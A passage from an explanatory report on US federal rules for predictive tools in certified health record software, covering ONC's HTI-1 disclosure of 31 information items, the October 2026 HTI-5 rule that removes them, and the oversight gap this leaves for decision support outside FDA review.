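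A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says these include its intended use, uses to avoid, and descriptions of the training and test data. Others cover how the developer validated the tool and how it would be monitored. The definition of a predictive tool, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes models that learn from data to produce a classification, so it could cover many extraction systems that support decisions. Developers have also had to manage the risks of these tools, but they could meet both requirements without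 testing a tool at the hospital that bought it.

In October 2026, ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date. ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

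ONC is probably right about busy clinicians, but many people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal, and some pointed out that hospitals' purchasing and safety teams also used the information. Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because much of the decision support in record systems falls outside the FDA's review. For those tools, the rule against discrimination is the main federal safeguard left, and it doesn't set a minimum recall. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update.
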